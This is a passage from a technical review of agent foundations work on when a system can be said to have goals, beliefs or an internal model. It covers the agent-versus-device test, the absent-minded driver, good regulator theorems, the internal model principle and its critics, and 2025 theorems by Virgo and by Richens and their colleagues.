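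The attribution this construction produces amounts to a belief that the system must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent. But they call the theorem a kind of no-go theorem, because it shows that systems that behave optimally for some goal have no common feature, apart from determinism, that an observer could test for.

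The theorem challenges the method that Orseau, McGill and Legg developed in *Agents and Devices* (2018) for estimating the probability that a system is an agent. The method compares device descriptions, which map inputs directly to outputs, with agent descriptions, which give a goal and assume that the system pursues it nearly optimally. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule.

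Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The scores below are negative log likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation, and each point lower multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

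| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The verdicts match what most people would say, and the method tolerates mistakes, since even the long detour counts strongly as agency. The no-go theorem rules out a test based only on whether some goal would make the behaviour optimal, but not a comparison that also counts the goal's complexity. The test environment for a policy has to include the whole policy, so as an explanation it is no shorter than the device description, and an observer who favours short descriptions would gain nothing by attributing it. By contrast, the device description of AlphaGo's policy network, one of Orseau and colleagues'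 examples, is a huge list of numerical weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

The method's weakness is that it depends heavily on the observer's choices. The triangle had only four possible goals, on a map that the observer already knew. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer allowed for changes of goal, the agent score was 30.3 and the device score was 64.5, so the path looked like an agent's. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.1 and the same path looked like a device's.

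A more general version would consider all computable descriptions and weight them by length. A device description could then include a program that plans for the goal, making it longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. This caps the evidence for agency, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time to weaken this effect. They accept that every physical system can be described either way, and present the result as a subjective probability. On that point they disagree less with McGregor and colleagues than the word "no-go" suggests.

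### Agents with limited memory

This assumes that the agent could have followed any policy. To model limited abilities, McGregor and colleagues compare only policies within a certain class, such as those that need little memory, and call a policy optimal if no other policy in the class does better.

Their main example adapts the absent-minded driver, a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to take the second one, but has no memory and can't tell whether any exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a probability p of continuing at each exit. The driver succeeds by continuing once and then turning off, which has probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The two deterministic policies, always continuing and always turning off, both fail with certainty. The only optimal memoryless policy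 is therefore random, so the determinism theorem no longer holds.

Value-laden filtering fails as well. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to turn off now. A memoryless driver who turns off with probability 0.99 would do better at it than this one, who still turns off only half the time. The proof of the filtering theorem doesn't apply because it builds a policy that switches plans after a particular history, and a driver without memory can't do that. The theorem holds for any class that contains all the policies such switches produce. The paper gives a similar counterexample for machines with a fixed, finite number of memory states.

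An observer can still attribute the goal and beliefs from the original problem to the driver, but can't update them by value-laden filtering. This is awkward for a theory of real agents, because they all have limited memory.

### Choosing between attributions

McGregor and colleagues compare their determinism theorem with the representation theorems of decision theory. In the versions by von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker, anyone whose preferences obey certain rules ranks options as if by expected value. Those theorems start from preferences, which McGregor and colleagues think an observer can't infer from behaviour without already knowing the person's beliefs. The classical representations are also unique apart from fairly simple transformations, whereas very different teleo-environments can single out the same behaviour.

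The framework does not rank these attributions. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues call the framework's lack of a counterpart to this idea a crucial gap. They suspect that bounded rationality will help fill it. The simplicity measure of Orseau and colleagues is another candidate. It would at least count against the test environment, but it would depend on the observer's choice of what counts as simple.

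The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment specifies only what the jar contains, so it can't represent the difference. McGregor and colleagues think that explaining an agent's delays and errors would require an account of how it processes information, and that adding one to their framework would require substantial new mathematics.

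## 2025: in what sense a good regulator has a model

In the definitions so far, the observer supplies a model and then checks whether the system fits it. Two papers from 2025 examine whether a suitable model must exist whenever a system does its job well. This idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It became a slogan through the title of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant and Ashby concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator was to build a model of the system, whereas engineers had until then treated this as one way among many.

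### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's setup has a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator is successful if it minimises the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Imran Thobani summarises the proof in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. If a successful regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state, they must all lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcome. Doing this for every state leaves a regulator whose action is a function of S. Conant and Ashby regard this as the simplest successful regulator, and it counts as a "model" of the system because of that function.

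The proof shows that some successful regulator is a function of the system's state, but the title says that every one is. Virgo and colleagues credit the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing the gap, Baez in a 2016 blog post and Wentworth in his 2021 post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. Baez wrote that he "got stuck" on the original paper and had to guess at its core.

A regulator can also be a function of S without modelling S. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt ends in the hole. A putter that always points at 63 degrees is then a successful regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, but it models nothing. Another post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the main theorem "correct but trivial and not very interesting".

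Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator store information before it knows which task the information is for. The regulator then needs a model because the stored information has to serve many possible tasks. Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer, writes a note, forgets the reading, and later has to accept or refuse bets on rain using only the note. If every bet is at even odds, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bets can come at any odds, the note has to determine the exact probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there is a bet worth taking at one and not at the other. If the note contains nothing superfluous, it amounts to the Bayesian belief about rain given the reading.

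### The internal model principle

Control theorists developed their own version of the slogan, the internal model principle, from 1976 onwards. Baltieri and colleagues restate Hepburn and Wonham's abstract form of it. They define a model as a map from a system onto a simpler one that preserves the dynamics, meaning that simplifying the state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then simplifying.

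A system that cycles through four phases, 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, has as a model a two-state machine that alternates between "even" and "odd", because an even phase always leads to an odd one and vice versa. Grouping the phases as {0, 1} and {2, 3} doesn't give a model, because phase 0 leads to a phase in the same group and phase 1 leads to the other group, so the two-state machine would have no definite next state.

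The principle concerns an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" that they disturb, and a controller that acts on the plant. It needs four assumptions:

- The environment runs by itself, and the controller sees the state of the plant.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
- Once the system has settled there, the controller also runs by itself, so that its next state depends only on its current one.
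- Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

Baltieri and colleagues call the assumption that the controller runs by itself "quite a strong assumption". It fails for a controller that has to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin of error, such as a thermostat keeping a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They find the final assumption hard to motivate. It would mean, for example, that if the environment is the weather, the same weather could never occur with two different room temperatures.

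Without the final assumption, the controller is still a model of the whole settled system, including itself. The proof maps each state of the whole system to the controller's part of it. This map preserves the dynamics because the controller runs by itself. With the final assumption, the controller is also a model of the environment alone.

Baltieri and colleagues then show that any such model gives an interpretation in the sense of the 2021 paper, but with possibilistic beliefs, which are sets of states that the system considers possible, without probabilities. The belief attached to "even" is {0, 2}, the set of phases that the map takes to "even", and the belief attached to "odd" is {1, 3}.

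This is a very limited kind of filtering, because the controller runs by itself and observations never change the result. To make this consistent, the theorem attributes to the controller a blurred model of the cycle, in which phases 0 and 2 can each lead to either 1 or 3. Even if an observation reveals that the current phase is 0, the next phase under this model could still be 1 or 3, just as if the observation had revealed phase 2. The attributed beliefs also never overlap, since each phase maps to only one controller state. No controller of this kind could have one state that means "0 or 1" and another that means "certainly 0".

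### A rock that models the waves

Thobani objects that the principle's notion of a model is so permissive that it covers things with no model. The version he considers is stricter than the definition of Baltieri and colleagues, because it also requires different environment states to correspond to different controller states.

One of his examples is the suspension spring of a bicycle on ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length and its rate of change correspond exactly to the height and slope of the ground, and the system meets the principle's assumptions. But the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so it could not be used on its own to predict the next stretch.

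A defender could require that the environment no longer affects the controller once the system has settled. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock. At even times, a rock on the beach coincides with a high wave and a rock on the seabed with a low one, and at odd times this is reversed. Grouping the rock's combinations of position and decay accordingly gives two states that match the waves perfectly, although no wave after the first touches the rock.

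Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because identifying its grouped states would take an infinitely long list of clock readings. This part of the argument doesn't work for waves this regular, since knowing whether the number of hours is even or odd is enough. His main point, that the rock doesn't use the correspondence for anything, still holds. In his view, a genuine model makes predictions that help an agent succeed at a task.

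### The theorem for embodied agents

Virgo and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the controller runs by itself. Their agent is a Moore machine that outputs r(x) in state x and moves to state u(x, s) after receiving sensor value s. The environment is a Mealy machine that takes an action a in state y and gives its next state y′ and the sensor value s together, written e(y, a) = (y′, s). When the two interact, the action is the agent's output, a = r(x), and the pair (x, y) moves to (u(x, s), y′).

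The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. G may concern the environment, like the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, like an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R with three properties:

- R contains at least one pair.
- R is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it.
- R lies inside G.

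R and G each define a map. The belief map ψ(x) is the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. The observer interprets this set as the environment states that the agent considers possible when it is in state x. The normative map φ(x) is the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G, which are the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal.

The possibilistic counterpart of Bayes' rule is simple. If an agent knows that the environment is somewhere in a set B, takes action a and receives s, the states still possible are

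update(B, a, s) = { y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B }.

The belief map is consistent if update(ψ(x), r(x), s) always lies inside ψ(u(x, s)). The new belief must include every state in the update, but it can include others too, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

The main step of the proof is that R is forward-closed if and only if ψ is consistent. Suppose R is forward-closed. Any y′ in update(ψ(x), r(x), s) comes from some y in ψ(x) that leads to y′ and produces s. Since (x, y) is in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is too, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). Conversely, suppose ψ is consistent. For any pair (x, y) in R, the next environment state y′ is in the update and therefore in ψ(u(x, s)), so the next pair is in R.

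The other two properties translate directly. R is non-empty exactly when the agent has a non-empty belief in at least one of its states, and R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs about that environment, according to which its goal is satisfied now and will remain so.

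Allowing the agent to forget makes consistency easy to satisfy, since an observer could always say that the agent considers every state possible. The goal restricts which beliefs the observer can attribute, because they must be precise enough to guarantee success.

The result is more general than the internal model principle. The agent may see only part of its environment, and regulation needs to work from only some starting states. The environment can also be imagined, so an observer may attribute to the agent a model of any environment in which it would succeed. However, the proof covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), which adopts the theorem, considers it an improvement to treat the model as an outside observer's interpretation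 rather than an intrinsic representation.

### An agent with three states

Suppose the environment has a fixed value, 0 or 1, and shows it at every step. The agent starts in state "?" and then copies what it sees, moving to state 0 or state 1. Its goal is never to hold a wrong value, so G consists of the pairs (?, 0), (?, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

All of G is forward-closed, so the observer can take R = G. State "?" then means "0 or 1", and state 0 means "certainly 0". If the agent in state "?" sees a 0, its belief {0, 1} is updated to {0}, which is the belief attached to its new state. An agent in state 0, according to its beliefs, can't see a 1, so consistency doesn't restrict what happens if it does.

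The observer could also have chosen a smaller regulating set. This example has eight, and each gives different beliefs:

| Regulating set | State "?" | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (?, 0), (?, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0 or 1 | certainly 0 | certainly 1 |
| (?, 0), (0, 0) | certainly 0 | certainly 0 | nothing possible |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | nothing possible | certainly 0 | certainly 1 |

Virgo and colleagues call "nothing possible" an absurd belief, which is harmless as long as the agent never enters that state. In the middle row, the observer treats the agent as being certain of the value before the agent has looked.

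If the observer uses the largest regulating set, the beliefs it attributes to the agent depend on the goal. When every outcome counts as good, that set contains all six pairs, including (0, 1) and (1, 0). All three states then mean "0 or 1", and the observer attributes no knowledge to the agent, even though it copies perfectly.

### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues test their theorem on a doorstop. It has one state, one action and one sensor value, and it does its job by staying where it is. The theorem applies, so the doorstop "has a model". Its belief is that the environment is somewhere in R, and this belief never has to change because R is forward-closed. R may be a very complicated set, but all its complexity comes from the environment.

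Because the theorem applies to doorstops, it can't by itself establish anything about internal structure. The three-state example shows the same problem with an agent that could have learned something. An agent that ignores its sensor and stays in "?" also never holds a wrong value, so it is as good a regulator as the copying agent, despite permanently believing "0 or 1".

Virgo and colleagues accept this. Robots and simulated creatures in artificial life often succeed with no apparent model, and the theorem accommodates them by letting the model be trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, who searches for clues and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change with the evidence. They say the difference is how far a system is "intertwined" with its environment, relying on feedback between its own state and the state of the world. This also answers much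 of Thobani's objection, although they don't mention him, because a rock may have a model but an uninteresting one. However, they don't define intertwinedness or give a way to measure it, so their reply names the problem without solving it.

A stronger goal can rule out the trivial model. Suppose that from the second step on, the three-state agent must also press a button that matches the environment's value, and must succeed from "?" whichever value that is. Its state alone determines which button it presses, so it must be in different states after seeing 0 and after seeing 1. The observer can't attribute the same belief to both states, because each belief must guarantee that the button is right. As in Wentworth's repair, the model becomes informative once different circumstances require different actions.

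### Regulator theorems in agent foundations

Agent foundations researchers hoped that the internal model principle could help with the agent-like structure problem by serving as a selection theorem, a result that lets them infer a system's structure from the behaviour that some process selects for. Alfred Harwood accepts the proof in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, written during a fellowship at Dovetail, but concludes that the principle is not very helpful for this purpose.

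Harwood's simplest example is a pair of accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Under the principle, each is a model of the other, but if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before. Harwood expects an agent's world-model to respond when the world changes. He also objects that the principle doesn't require the controller to act on anything, that it doesn't allow for randomness, and that it applies only once the system is in a good state. An optimiser has to reach a good state from a bad one, so it needs a model of the bad states too.

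Virgo and colleagues' theorem meets some of these objections. Their agents can respond to their sensors and act on their environments, although the doorstop example shows that they don't have to. But the theorem still leaves out randomness, and it applies only to systems that are already succeeding, so it doesn't cover how an agent recovers from failure.

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025), comes closer to what Harwood wants. In its theorem, unlike in Richens and Everitt's, the experimenter gives the agent goals, such as reaching one state, staying there for three steps and then going back.

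The agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects. Suppose an action has a certain effect with unknown probability. The experimenter asks the agent to try the action 100 times and lets it choose between two targets, "at most k effects" and "more than k effects". A capable agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. If its choice switches around k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives an approximate model of the environment, which becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at longer goals.

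| | Virgo and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Deterministic, and the agent may see only part of it | Random, and the agent sees its full state |
| Success required | Staying in one good set from at least one starting state | Nearly the best possible performance on many goals with several steps |
| Conclusion | An observer who knows the environment can attribute a model of it to the agent | An experimenter who doesn't know the environment can recover its approximate dynamics from the agent's choices |

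Richens and colleagues make much stronger assumptions than Virgo and colleagues, and reach a much stronger conclusion. Their theorem applies only to agents that can pursue a variety of goals, which rules out a doorstop. An experimenter can also learn something new about the world from such an agent, whereas the observer in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues has to know the environment's dynamics to construct the beliefs. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues, like that of Richens and Everitt, can't show whether the agent represents the model internally, because a huge look-up table that made the same choices would yield the same world-model.
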